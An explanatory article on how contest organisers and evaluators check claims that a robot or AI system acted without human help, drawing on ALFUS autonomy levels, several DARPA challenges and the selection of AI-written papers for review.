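# How competitions and evaluators verify how much a system acts without human help

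## What it means to act without human help

Contest organisers, regulators and evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) often have to decide whether a machine did something by itself, such as crossing an obstacle course, driving through a city or producing a proof. Engineers call the ability to act without human help autonomy. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a common reference in robotics from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and what it senses, "without human intervention".

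A claim that a system acted without human help is hard to check because it is a claim that something did not happen. A judge can watch a robot climb a staircase, but to establish that nobody helped, the judge has to look everywhere that help could have come from, and that search has no natural end. It becomes manageable once the organisers have settled whose help counts, when the run starts and ends, which kinds of human act count, and who does the checking. A run is the period, with a declared start and end, in which someone judges the system's performance. An intervention is any human act during a run that changes what the system does or the situation it faces.

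In August 2021 the Port Hueneme Division of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center (NSWC PHD) announced a small contest in which robots would race through a one-third-scale model of a ship's interior, with a steep staircase and a hatch. Its *Ship Maintenance "Robot Rodeo" Program Overview* (2021) gives a fully autonomous run a ten-minute bonus and defines autonomy as "having no human control when the robot is within the course". The definition applies only within the course, so people may handle a robot once it has crossed back over the starting gate into the staging area. A single operator may exchange wireless messages with the robot and safety officers may order an emergency stop, but the rest of the team must stay off the radio. The chief judge's decisions are final. NSWC PHD planned to have cameras in the staging area and to record the operator's screen, although the only use it mentioned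 for the screen recording was a live broadcast.

The same rules are much less precise about which kinds of human act are allowed. The operator may "provide inputs" to the robot during a run, but NSWC PHD does not explain which inputs amount to control. It is unclear, for example, whether a team keeps its ten minutes if the operator tells the robot that the hatch opens to the left. Two passages also conflict, since one allows a team to switch off a stuck robot and clear the obstacle by hand, and the other bars team members from entering the course at all.

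### Six kinds of help

Much of this trouble comes from treating different kinds of human help as if they were the same. There are at least six kinds, and a system can work without one kind while depending heavily on another.

| Kind of help | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical handling | Touches, moves or repairs the system, or changes its surroundings, during the run | A team member lifts a stuck robot over a kerb |
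| Teleoperation | Steers the system from a distance through a control device | A driver with a joystick guides a robot through a doorway |
| Supervision | Watches the run and may send limited commands | A supervisor sees two robots searching the same room and sends one of them elsewhere |
| Supplied information | Tells the system something it would otherwise have to find out | An operator types in that the stairs are behind the second door |
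| Preparation | Works on this particular run before it starts | A team walks the course the day before and draws the robot a map |
| Selection | Chooses, after the runs, which results to submit or publish | A company films twenty attempts and posts the one that worked |

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a vocabulary for unmanned vehicles and robots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines teleoperation to include assigning small successive goals "on a continuous basis". A person who keeps clicking the next spot on a map is therefore teleoperating the robot, even without a joystick. A supervisor, as the framework uses the term, gives directions at the level of the whole mission and can assign an operator to a robot in difficulty. Because the two roles differ in how detailed and how frequent their commands are, contest rules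 that permit a supervisor have to limit both.

Information supplied by a human is a form of help that is easy to overlook, because nobody has to touch the controls. NIST describes a "robotic follower", an unmanned vehicle that retraces the path of a vehicle driven by a soldier. On its own in open country, the robot mistakes tall grass for an obstacle and slows down. If it has the lead vehicle's path and speed, it can treat the grass as passable and drive faster. The follower steers itself the whole way, but a human has done the difficult part of perceiving and judging the terrain.

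Because people build every machine, only work done for a particular run counts as preparation. Writing software that lets a robot climb stairs is ordinary engineering, but measuring the staircase it will climb tomorrow and entering the height of each step is preparation.

### Autonomy, capability and scripts

How much help a system received is separate from how good it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an AI agent, a program that takes actions in pursuit of a task, is designed to operate without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is, and a weak agent can have a great deal if its task is simple enough. Likewise, a robot that finishes a course under a skilled driver's guidance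 may be a worse machine than one that gets halfway alone.

Evaluators do not always distinguish autonomy from performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well a system performs. In a draft revision of its vocabulary, ISO suggests judging the degree of autonomy by both independence from humans and the quality of decision making. This combined measure may suit a designer deciding how much to entrust to a robot, but it is a poor guide for checking a claim about human help, because a system's decisions could improve while people helped it just as much as before.

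The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy*, a 2016 report by advisers to the US Department of Defense, classes systems as automated if they follow prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. In the board's view, an autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them based on its understanding of the situation. The board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. An autonomous system must therefore respond in some way to the conditions it meets, as well as act without a helper.

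### Four test cases

Suppose a robot arm pours coffee by replaying movements that an engineer recorded yesterday. A claim of "no intervention during the run" would be true, but a claim of autonomy would be false, because NIST requires a fully autonomous system to adapt to operational and environmental conditions. In a list of open issues, NIST describes scripted operation as a preloaded sequence that does not adapt, even if the machine has sensors for safety. The engineer gave all the help before the run, and a judge can easily expose this by moving the cup ten centimetres after the engineer has left.

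If a safety operator holds a stop button throughout a run but never presses it, the robot ran without intervention but not unattended. The operator was watching and had a control channel, which is a path by which a person can pass information or commands to the system. An emergency stop, as NIST defines it, cuts the power and overrides every other control, and the robot cannot continue until an operator resets it. Such a button cannot steer the robot, but it can save it from a collision, so if the operator presses it and the run then continues, the record should include both the press and the reset.

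The easiest case to judge is a person who only gives the signal that starts the run. Setting a task does not make a system less autonomous, since even autonomous systems as NIST describes them receive their missions from an operator or another system. Repeating the signal two minutes later to restart a frozen robot is an intervention. A team member can also make the task slightly easier by waiting for a corridor to empty before giving the start signal, which organisers can prevent by having a judge give it.

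The hardest case is a person who approves every step and changes none. For example, an AI agent pauses before each of forty steps, and someone clicks "approve" each time. Each click changes what the agent does, since it would otherwise wait indefinitely, so each counts as an intervention under the definition given above. Feng and colleagues would likewise rate the agent's autonomy as low. Yet the person contributes nothing to the content of the work. NIST defines intervention more narrowly, as an "unanticipated action or input" that the task needs, so none of the clicks would count, because everyone expected them. An honest report would say that the person approved forty steps and changed none, and give the time spent on each, so that readers could apply either definition. The time matters because the arrangement may be nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves decisions but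 rarely examines them.

### The ALFUS framework and the trouble with a single level

Many engineers have tried to rate such differences on a scale. One of the more elaborate attempts is Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS, which a working group of US government agencies and their contractors began in 2003 under NIST's sponsorship. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a system along three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. The paper uses a washing machine to show why independence alone is not enough, since the machine runs a whole cycle without human interaction but nobody would call it highly autonomous for that reason. An ant and a robot might both get the top score for independence, even though their missions and environments have almost nothing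 in common.

Evaluators score each axis from several measurements. For human independence these include:

- the share of mission time in which operators interact with the system;
- the share of the mission plan that people made beforehand;
- the level at which people give orders, from assigning a mission down to controlling individual motors;
- the operator's workload.

Under the framework, help from supervisors, teammates and operators affects a system's level of autonomy, but help from mechanics, developers and bystanders does not. That is reasonable for a military buyer who wants to know how many soldiers a robot will occupy, but in a contest it would leave out an engineer who repairs the software halfway through.

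Huang and colleagues also provide a reference scale from 0 to 10. At 0, a person operates the machine by remote control. Around 1, the person decides and supplies waypoints, and interacts for 66 to 95 per cent of the time. Around 4, the person approves decisions and sets tactical goals, and interacts for 36 to 65 per cent of the time. Around 7, the person provides strategic goals and interacts for 6 to 35 per cent of the time. At 10, interaction approaches zero. The forty approvals do not match any single level. If each click takes two seconds and the run lasts two hours, the person interacts for about one per cent of the time, which puts the agent near 10, but the person's role is to approve decisions, which puts it at 4.

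Averaging scores for different kinds of human help hides which kind a system received. Suppose two delivery robots work in the same building. An operator steers Robot A for half of its run, but no person planned its route. Robot B runs without intervention, but a person laid out half of its plan in advance. If an evaluator turns each human share into a score out of ten, with ten for no human share, and weights the two equally, Robot A scores 5 for intervention and 10 for planning, Robot B scores 10 and 5, and both average 7.5. A contest that bans teleoperation would disqualify Robot A and admit Robot B, but nobody could tell them apart by their averages. Combining all three axes into one score loses even more information. Huang and colleagues list three profiles for mission, environment and independence (5, 5, 5; 2, 5, 8; and 7, 2, 6) that each add up to 15, and they call a single index for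 the whole system "probably" over-simplified.

Other proposals are simpler. *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2011) proposes a single number for ground vehicles, based on tests of the vehicle's components apart from any mission or environment. That avoids arguments about whose terrain was harder, but a rating of a vehicle's potential does not show what people did during a particular run. *Coming to Terms* (Newman, 2020) rejects graded scales altogether, arguing that an actor either performs a task autonomously or has supervision. This is right for one moment and one kind of help, since somebody either steered the robot through the doorway or did not. But a run contains hundreds of such moments, and a single yes or no would treat a robot that received one brief correction like one under constant steering. It is more useful to report the amount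 of each of the six kinds of help separately. Researchers have since proposed levels for AI agents too, though *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) found no standard way of measuring them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false claim about human involvement can either understate or overstate how much people helped. Understatement is the more familiar problem. For example, a company might show a robot folding shirts "by itself" while someone in the next room moves its arms with a handset. Exaggerating a system's independence in this way helps companies win prizes, customers and investment.

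The opposite misrepresentation is to claim more human involvement than there was. For example, a lender might tell applicants that a loan officer decides every case when the officer passes on the software's decisions without reading them. People have reason to do this when a law or a customer requires human judgement, or when they want credit for work that a machine did. A firm may even be tempted to make both kinds of claim about the same product, telling investors that the system runs alone and a regulator that staff control it.

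Checking for the two errors requires different evidence. A recording of the hidden operator is enough to refute the claim about the shirts, but no single recording can confirm it, because help might have come through a channel the camera did not cover. The lender claims that a person did do some work, and such work usually leaves traces, such as how long each file stayed open, which verdicts the officer changed, and what reasons the officer wrote down. If a lender can produce none of these for a year of decisions, that is evidence against its claim.

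## Help before the start and after the finish

A judge who watches a whole run still cannot rule out preparation before it or selection after it. The clearest example of preparation comes from a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert.

### The 2005 Grand Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the race on 8 October 2005. It offered $2 million to the fastest vehicle that finished a 132-mile course in under ten hours. In DARPA's first race, in March 2004, the best vehicle had covered about 7 miles. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) quotes the central rule, which required vehicles to show "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times" during the qualifying event and the race.

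DARPA's own staff did intervene during the race. A crew followed each vehicle with a wireless stop control, and officials paused a slower robot whenever a faster one caught up, so that the faster one could pass it like a parked car. They also stopped TerraMax, a very large truck, at sunset and let it finish the next day. DARPA described TerraMax's night in the desert as free of human intervention, apart from the commands to stop and resume and five gallons of diesel. All of these interventions came from officials with no stake in any particular vehicle.

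Teams could help their vehicles before the start. DARPA closed the general area of the route to them from 29 July and revealed the exact course only two hours before each start. The first vehicle set off at 6:40 in the morning, so its team would have received the route at about 4:40. The route was a list of 2,935 waypoints on a CD-ROM, with coordinates, corridor widths and speed limits. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) note in *Stanley* that this file already fixed the approximate route, so no robot had to work out its own way across the desert. The robots still had to find the road and avoid obstacles at speed.

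Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, which entered two vehicles called Sandstorm and H1ghlander, had people edit the route in the time left. *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005) describes this work as detailing the path, setting speeds, applying knowledge of the terrain and verifying the result. The team had prepared in a similar way for the 2004 race. It assembled a map of about 50,000 square miles around the race corridor, and planning software and a group of human experts used the map to produce a route.

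Such work helps because a robot's sensors have a short range. The laser sensors on Stanley, the Stanford Racing Team's converted Volkswagen, covered the ground up to 25 metres ahead, which a vehicle travelling at 35 miles per hour crosses in 1.6 seconds. A robot that must be able to stop for anything it detects has to drive slowly. If it has reliable information that the ground to either side is safe, it can plan to swerve instead and drive faster. The robot must have some of that information before it arrives.

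Stanford also processed the route file, but with a program and no human editing. The program added points where the course curved, shifted them to soften the bends, fitted a smooth curve through them and gave each one a speed. To decide where to shift the points, it minimised a sum of three terms:

- the squared distance between each point and its original position;
- a penalty for sharp angles between successive segments;
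- a term that grows without limit as a point approaches the edge of the corridor.

The speed at each point was the lowest of three values: DARPA's limit, the speed from which the vehicle could brake in time for what came next, and the speed that kept sideways acceleration on a bend to 0.75 metres per second squared. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the third value is √(0.75 × 50), or about 6.1 metres per second (14 miles per hour), which could be calculated without anyone looking at the bend. Processing the whole course took about 20 seconds on a laptop, after which, Thrun and colleagues report, the robot received no further information about the environment or the race.

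The two approaches differed most on rough ground. Stanley could slow for ruts only after hitting the first one. It then regained speed gradually, so that it would meet any nearby ruts at a lower speed. A person who knows that a stretch is rough can write a lower speed into the route, so that the vehicle slows down in time. Gutierrez and colleagues similarly wrote that good human drivers use foreknowledge of a course to slow down for harsh terrain, but that robots did not yet do this without preplanning.

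Stanley won in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes (DARPA's figure and the team's differ by 50 seconds). Sandstorm came second in 7 hours, 4 minutes and 50 seconds and H1ghlander third in 7 hours and 14 minutes, according to Carnegie Mellon Today's *Sandstorm and H1ghlander Take Second and Third in DARPA Grand Challenge*. Twenty-three vehicles started and five finished.

The winning team did not edit its route, so the race showed that a vehicle could win without route editing. It did not show whether editing helped, because the vehicles also differed in their sensors, software and mechanics, and eleven minutes is a small margin in a seven-hour race. Measuring the effect of editing would have required sending the same vehicle over the course twice, once with the edited route and once with DARPA's original.

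Editing could not have fully replaced the robot's own perception, because an editor working from maps could not mark obstacles that DARPA had yet to place. DARPA had announced more than a year earlier, at a conference for prospective entrants, that it would put obstacles on the route that would stop any vehicle that failed to detect them. Programme manager Ron Kurjanowicz warned teams that satellite navigation alone would not be enough.

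### What changed in 2007

DARPA's next race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, took place on the roads of a former air force base in California, where robots had to deal with other traffic. This time DARPA split the course information into two files. Teams received the road network file, which served as a map, on 1 November, two days before the race. Each team received the mission file, which listed the checkpoints its vehicle had to visit in order, only five minutes before launch.

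Teams had far longer than in 2005 to work on the map, but almost no time to work on the route. A person could easily study a road network and add notes to it in two days. Five minutes was enough to load a file and check that the software had accepted it, but hardly enough for a group of editors to go through a whole mission by hand.

DARPA may have made the change because of the Red Team's editing. The timing makes this plausible, but DARPA's account of the event does not mention route editing. The reason it gives is that teams then had no advance knowledge of their missions, "creating a truly autonomous driving test". DARPA would have had good reason to withhold the mission even if nobody had edited a route in 2005, because the new task required more planning. The desert course had one corridor to follow, whereas in town a vehicle had to choose its own way through a network, and in one qualifying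 test it had to recognise a roadblock, make a U-turn and plan a new route. Teams that knew the order of the checkpoints in advance could have done much of that planning for the vehicle.

### Whose judgement is it?

People who regard route editing as legitimate engineering can point out that human racing drivers also study a course before they drive it, and nobody thinks less of their driving for it. Every team in 2005 had the same file and the same two hours. Real users would prepare too. DARPA chose the desert route to represent military resupply missions, and an army would normally look at a map before sending trucks across a desert. On this view, a contest that forbids preparation tests a situation few customers will ever face.

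The objection is that a racing driver who studies the course also drives it. When an editor decides that a robot should take a certain stretch at 15 miles per hour, a human has judged the terrain and the robot carries out that judgement some hours later. The same instruction sent by radio during the race would have been an intervention, yet its effect on the vehicle is the same. The Grand Challenge was also supposed to produce a robot that could cross what Thrun and colleagues call "unrehearsed" terrain, and a team that goes over the route in detail beforehand has partly rehearsed it.

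Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different claims. One is that a team can get a driverless vehicle across this particular desert, and the other is that the vehicle can cross deserts in general. To tell which claim a result supports, evaluators can ask whether the same preparation would work on a course that nobody on the team has seen.

| Preparation for the desert races | Would it serve an unseen course? |
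|---|---|
| Stanford's smoothing program | Yes, given a route file in the same format |
| Stanford's rule for slowing on rough ground, with settings learned from a human driver | Yes, on similar terrain |
| The Red Team's map of the region | Only if the course lies within the region |
| The Red Team's edited path and speeds | No |

Stanley's rule for rough ground shows that the test does not penalise all human help. Thrun and colleagues recorded a person driving in rugged terrain and used the recording to set how hard a shock Stanley should tolerate and how quickly it should regain speed. Those settings also reflect human judgement, but Stanley has to apply them to ground that nobody has examined for it.

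The regional map is harder to classify, so anyone using the test must specify how different the unseen course should be. A delivery robot that works only with a prepared map of its own city may be satisfactory there, but it would be misleading to say that it can find its way around cities in general.

The same people could prepare a new course in another two hours, but the vehicle would still depend on their editing, so an honest description of the result would include them and their hours. To find out how much this work contributes, organisers can have teams hand over their finished software and data, then run each robot on both the announced course and a new one of similar difficulty. If a robot does much worse on the new course, a good part of its result on the announced course probably came from the preparation.

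### Keeping a course unknown

DARPA went further in its Subterranean Challenge, in which teams sent robots into underground courses to find and locate objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. Teams at the September 2021 final got no route file. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) described the use of knowledge from earlier runs as "not expressly prohibited", but DARPA tried to make that knowledge useless.

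Each team had a human supervisor, and a ban on using what supervisors remembered from earlier runs would have been hard to enforce. No judge can tell whether a supervisor sends a robot left because of what its camera shows or because of something remembered from the day before. Changing the course is easier, and DARPA planned to add sections, block passages, introduce obstacles and move the objects between runs. Once it had announced the site, teams could enter only for their scored runs.

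Even after the course changes, a team can learn about the current layout from another team that has just run it. So for the deciding round, DARPA kept supervisors and support crews apart from everyone else, including their own colleagues, until they had competed. During that time they could not have phones or use wireless communications, and officials monitored the radio spectrum. Staff also watched the supervisor and crew during each run.

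The scoring also discouraged reliance on memory. DARPA expected to hide 40 objects in the deciding round and to accept 45 reports of their locations, so a team that found everything could make only five wrong reports. A supervisor who entered remembered positions from an earlier layout would soon have used up those five. Teams could still benefit from general familiarity with the site, such as how slippery its floors were or how badly radio signals carried, but much of that knowledge would also help a robot in other tunnels.

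Teams at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing reportedly built three-dimensional maps of the arena before they competed. A robot with such a map can work out where it is by matching its sensor readings to the map, which is much easier than making sense of an unfamiliar place. The map would be useless in another building, although the software that made it might not be. Human sprinters also know where the track goes, so a robot with a map of the track has no unusual advantage over them. Its time is still good evidence of how fast it can run, but poor evidence that it could find its way through an unfamiliar building. For events that test navigation, organisers could let teams map the hall and then rearrange the obstacles, as DARPA did in its underground competition.

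### Choosing among finished runs

Choosing which run to publish can make a system look more reliable than it is, even if the person choosing knows nothing about the course and never touches the robot. Suppose a system succeeds in 20 per cent of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that ten runs all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 89 per cent. If a company films all ten and publishes a successful one, the recording is genuine and shows a run without intervention, but viewers who take it as typical will believe the system is about five times as reliable as it is.

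If a system succeeds with probability *p* in each run, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a poor system will probably produce a success to report if it is run enough times.

| Success rate in a single run | At least one success in 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |

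The qualifying event for the 2005 desert race shows how much the choice of runs can matter. DARPA gave each of 43 teams at least three chances to drive a 2.5-mile test course. It reports that 23 teams finished at least one run, but only five completed all three. If each team had published only its best run, more than half would have appeared able to complete the course, although only about one in nine did so every time.

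Those figures also show the limits of the simple formula. If every vehicle had had the same chance of finishing on every run, a chance of about 22 per cent would account for the 23 teams that finished at least once in three attempts. But the expected number finishing all three would then have been about half a team, and five did, because some vehicles were much better than others. One success is therefore some evidence of ability but a poor measure of reliability. DARPA used both single successes and repeated runs to choose its semi-finalists. Applicants first sent in a video they had made themselves, and staff then visited 118 teams and had each vehicle drive a standard course three times.

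Contest organisers can fairly easily stop teams from counting only their best runs, because they see every attempt. In the Subterranean final, DARPA added each team's scores from two first-round runs instead of taking the better one, then used a single run to decide the final ranking. A team could repeat a run only if an emergency or some other cause outside its control had ended it, and the chief judge decided which cases qualified. A company that tests its own product can choose which runs to report, unless it announces beforehand how many it will make and then reports them all.

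Selection can also add human judgement to the result, depending on how people choose. Picking out the successes takes no skill when a robot either climbs the stairs or falls down them, but with written work someone has to recognise which pieces are good. Suppose a system writes ten papers, of which two are good. Someone who picks three at random has a 53 per cent chance of including a good one. An expert who can always recognise good work would raise that chance to 100 per cent without any change to the system.

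In 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written but not which. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Sakana AI said that the system had produced the papers from start to finish without human editing, but its staff had chosen the three from a larger number of generated papers.

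The statement about editing is compatible with the selection, which happened after the system had written the papers. But "one in three" is the success rate among papers that people had already picked as promising, not the rate at which the system writes acceptable papers. To estimate that rate, readers would need to know how many papers the system had finished and, ideally, what reviewers thought of a random sample of them. The selection also added expert judgement to the result, because the staff who chose the papers knew what a good machine-learning paper looks like.

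Later that year Agents4Science, an online conference organised from Stanford University, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and asked submitters to declare how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from people. These declarations are far more informative than a statement that an AI wrote the paper. But a team could answer all four questions truthfully without mentioning how many other papers it had discarded.

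## Who may help during a run, and what they may see

Some contests allow people to help a robot during a run, so the organisers have to decide how much help to permit and how to keep it from becoming full control. Across three contests, DARPA has limited help by degrading the connection between people and robots, restricting how many people can use it, hiding some of the robots' data from the crew, and reserving part of the task for software.

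### The Robotics Challenge of 2015

DARPA launched its Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Japan. At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, closing a valve and climbing stairs.

DARPA meant to allow human operators in its Robotics Challenge, but it wanted them to rely on what it called task-level autonomy rather than teleoperation. With task-level autonomy, an operator gives a command such as "Open the door" and the robot works out where the handle is, how hard to push and how to move its limbs. *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), the official account, explains that DARPA deliberately made the connection to the robots worse to push teams towards this approach.

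At the trials in December 2013, the connection alternated between good and bad minutes. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) reports 1 megabit per second with a delay of 50 milliseconds each way in the good minutes, and 100 kilobits per second with a delay of half a second in the bad ones. Network conditions at the finals were harsher. *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, by IWL, the company that made the network device, describes two links. One was always on but carried at most 9,600 bits per second. The other ran at 300 megabits per second, but only for one second at a time, with blackouts in between. The blackouts became shorter on average as a run went on and stopped after 45 minutes.

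These limits restricted what operators could see much more than what they could command. On the slow link, a 100-byte command takes less than a tenth of a second, but even a compressed 20-kilobyte photograph takes about 17 seconds. A single burst on the fast link could carry as much as the slow link would in almost nine hours. Operators could therefore send short instructions at any time, but often had to wait for a good view of the robot's surroundings, a delay that a robot able to find the door handle by itself would have avoided.

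Engineers from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which came second, recall in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) that having a person help locate objects in the sensor data slowed their runs, because the operators had to wait through several blackouts. An hour still left them enough time to wait. They had tried to add some autonomy, but their robot did all eight tasks under "scrupulous direct teleoperation".

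The blackout schedule also somewhat favoured slow runs. Team KAIST of South Korea won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds, about half a minute before the blackouts would have ended. IHMC took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon University, came third in 55 minutes and 15 seconds, so both were still running after the blackouts ended.

Other teams relied on their operators to very different degrees. According to MIT Technology Review, MIT's operators could show their robot roughly where to look for a lever and let it work out the movements. NimbRo, a team from the University of Bonn, had nine people control its robot during different tasks, one of whom wore a virtual-reality headset. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how, as the rules allowed, the team also put a computer on the robot's side of DARPA's network device to store and pass on the robot's data.

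Both teams completed seven of the eight tasks, NimbRo in 34 minutes and MIT in a little over 50, so nobody could infer from a team's score how much its operators had done. The difference in time does not prove that direct control was better, because the robots were also different. Dennis Hong, who led a team from the University of California, Los Angeles, told Computerworld that many finalists used little autonomy because they lacked the time and money to build it.

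When DARPA announced the finals in 2014, it encouraged the operators on site to draw on data, computers and people elsewhere, and it did not try to limit the number of helpers. It also ruled out physical help for a robot that fell or got stuck, but at the finals teams could rescue a robot in exchange for a time penalty.

*Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017) describes a study in which observers sat with the operators of 20 teams in their control rooms and watched all 23 teams from the field. Observers needed to be in the control rooms because a robot reaching for a valve looks much the same from the field whether a person or a program chose the movement. The other three teams did not consent to control-room observation, so there is no comparable record of what their operators did. An organiser who needs such a record for every entrant would have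 to make this observation a condition of entry.

### One supervisor underground

Rock and tunnel walls block radio signals, so DARPA had less need to degrade the connection in the Subterranean Challenge and focused on restricting who could help and how. The rules for the 2021 final allowed each team five people in the staging area. Only one of them, the human supervisor, could command the robots wirelessly once the run had begun. The other four were a pit crew, who could launch and repair robots, change batteries and modify software.

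The supervisor was allowed to steer a robot by hand, but DARPA did not expect this to be practical. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021), by the team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, reports that poor communications prevented direct teleoperation, which could otherwise have replaced complex decision-making software.

A supervisor's attention was limited too. With six robots and an hour-long run, one person has an average of ten minutes for each robot. In the earlier rounds, CERBERUS, the team that went on to win the final, gave its supervisor software to check on each robot, override its current behaviour with a high-level command and request particular sensor data (*CERBERUS*, 2022). In *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the team credits the single-supervisor rule with pushing entrants towards autonomy. It also reports that operator errors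 made up a significant fraction of the mistakes in its first two events, and blames them on pressure, too little practice and having to control several robots through several computers. These errors suggest that supervisors were still making important decisions.

To keep the pit crew from becoming extra supervisors, DARPA divided the robots' data into status data and course data. Status data, such as battery level, came mainly from sensors that measure the robot itself. Course data came from sensors that measure its surroundings, and included all maps and all information about the objects the robots had to find. The supervisor could see both kinds, but the crew could see only a limited selection of status data, on a separate display. The crew could also see camera images and similar data recorded inside the staging area, which they needed for calibration.

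The division had two weaknesses. Counts of wheel turns and changes of heading come from the robot's internal sensors, but plotting them gives a rough map of its route. More importantly, the supervisor and the crew could talk to each other without restriction. Suppose a robot returns to the staging area after missing a rope in poor light. The supervisor could tell a programmer in the crew about the miss, and the programmer could plug in a cable, make the detector more sensitive and send the robot back out. This is clearly an intervention, even though the programmer would have seen no course data and broken no rule.

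Recording such conversations would at least document the help. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports an experiment, adapted from the same challenge, in which researchers recorded what operators said as evidence of how they plan and make decisions.

The rules were stricter for safety officers, the pit crew members who carried wireless stop controls. They could help a drone take off and hover in the staging area, but once a robot had entered the course they could only stop it. A robot they stopped on the course had to stay inactive for the rest of the run, so a team could not gain by stopping a robot before it hit a wall. Only a stop triggered by the supervisor could be reset.

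Robots sent their findings to the team's base station, a computer that passed them on to DARPA for scoring, and the supervisor could also "serve as a buffer" between the two. For example, if a robot proposed twenty possible backpacks, the supervisor could look at the pictures and send only the convincing ones. This helped because DARPA accepted only a few more reports than there were objects. A team's score therefore reflected both the robots' ability to reach and photograph objects and a person's ability to recognise them.

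DARPA ran a virtual competition alongside the physical one, with no supervisor. Teams uploaded self-contained software, which had to select the findings to report. DARPA ran each entry several times on each of several hidden simulated courses and averaged the scores. It did not score any entry that needed a person to type a command. This approach is the cleanest way to exclude help during a run, but it works only for software that the organiser can run without the team.

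### The Triage Challenge

In the Triage Challenge, DARPA tried to take the supervisor's judgement out of the reports while still using physical robots. Teams send drones and ground robots into a mock disaster to locate actors and manikins with simulated injuries and assess them from a distance. Most of the tests, which DARPA calls gates, cover one skill each, such as finding casualties or measuring their heart rates. DARPA scheduled the final for November 2026.

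DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (version of 30 January 2026) divide the work into triage and navigation. Triage covers locating people, identifying casualties, assessing their health and assigning them to a category such as "urgent". On every course, software must do all of this without human intervention. Navigation covers planning a route and positioning the sensors, and people may do some or all of it, depending on the test. DARPA counts any use of a controller, keyboard or mouse as teleoperation and times it, so even clicking a destination on a map counts.

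The supervisor may not submit reports by hand, although supervisors in the Subterranean Challenge could. DARPA's scoring formula for the casualty-finding test shows how much manual reporting could raise a score. Each correct report adds points in proportion to the time left in the run, and each false alarm subtracts the same number, under the penalty DARPA set for a practice event in March 2026. Suppose there are ten casualties and, five minutes into a 15-minute run, the software reports eight of them along with four bushes. The score is 100 × (8 − 4)/10 × 10/15, or about 27. A person who glanced at the pictures and removed the bushes would raise it to about 53 with the same robots and software.

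The Triage Challenge doesn't allow a person to send reports by hand, so the software has to be good at rejecting false alarms as well as at finding people. This rule is also easier to check, because a single report sent by hand is a violation. To measure a supervisor's contribution in the Subterranean Challenge, a judge would have had to compare everything the robots proposed with everything the supervisor sent.

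The disadvantage is that a real rescue service would want someone to look at the pictures. DARPA partly addresses this with a separate test in which medics enter the course with a phone or tablet showing where the casualties are and how urgently they need help. Under the final rules, dated 24 August, casualties whom the medics treat in time account for 20 per cent of the mission score. Most of the rest depends on how quickly and accurately the machines find and classify people. The medics' judgement is part of what this test measures, but a supervisor who corrected reports would be doing work the software is supposed to do.

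### Separating sight from control

The two contests hide different information from the crew. In the Subterranean Challenge, the pit crew could not see what the robots sensed on the course. In the Triage Challenge, live sensor streams count as status data, because a pilot needs them to fly. DARPA instead restricts derived data, which software produces from those streams, such as a casualty report. A pilot may therefore watch live video of a man bleeding from the leg, but may not see whether the software has classified him as urgent.

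This makes sense if the aim is to stop people correcting the software, since a pilot who could see a wrong diagnosis could keep circling until it changed. But the January rules are inconsistent on this point. One passage lets supervisors see all types of data, while another says that teams in the single-skill tests may see no derived data except casualty locations.

DARPA also separates people physically. In the single-skill tests, the supervisor and operators work in a tent away from both the course and the launch zone, where the rest of the crew handle the robots. The two groups may discuss batteries and technical faults over radios that DARPA provides. The supervisor, who can command the robots, cannot see the course directly. Someone at the launch zone might glimpse a casualty through the entrance to the course but cannot command a robot. In August DARPA added that it will disqualify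 a team's run if the team uses the radios to describe the course or the casualties.

| | Subterranean Challenge final (2021) | Triage Challenge (rules of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | One person, who may command any robot and decide which reports to send | One or two people, who may steer and stop robots but not send reports |
| Pilots | None besides the supervisor | May steer one robot each |
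| Rest of the crew | May repair robots and change software, and may talk freely to the supervisor | May do the same work, but in the single-skill tests may speak to the supervisor only by radio |
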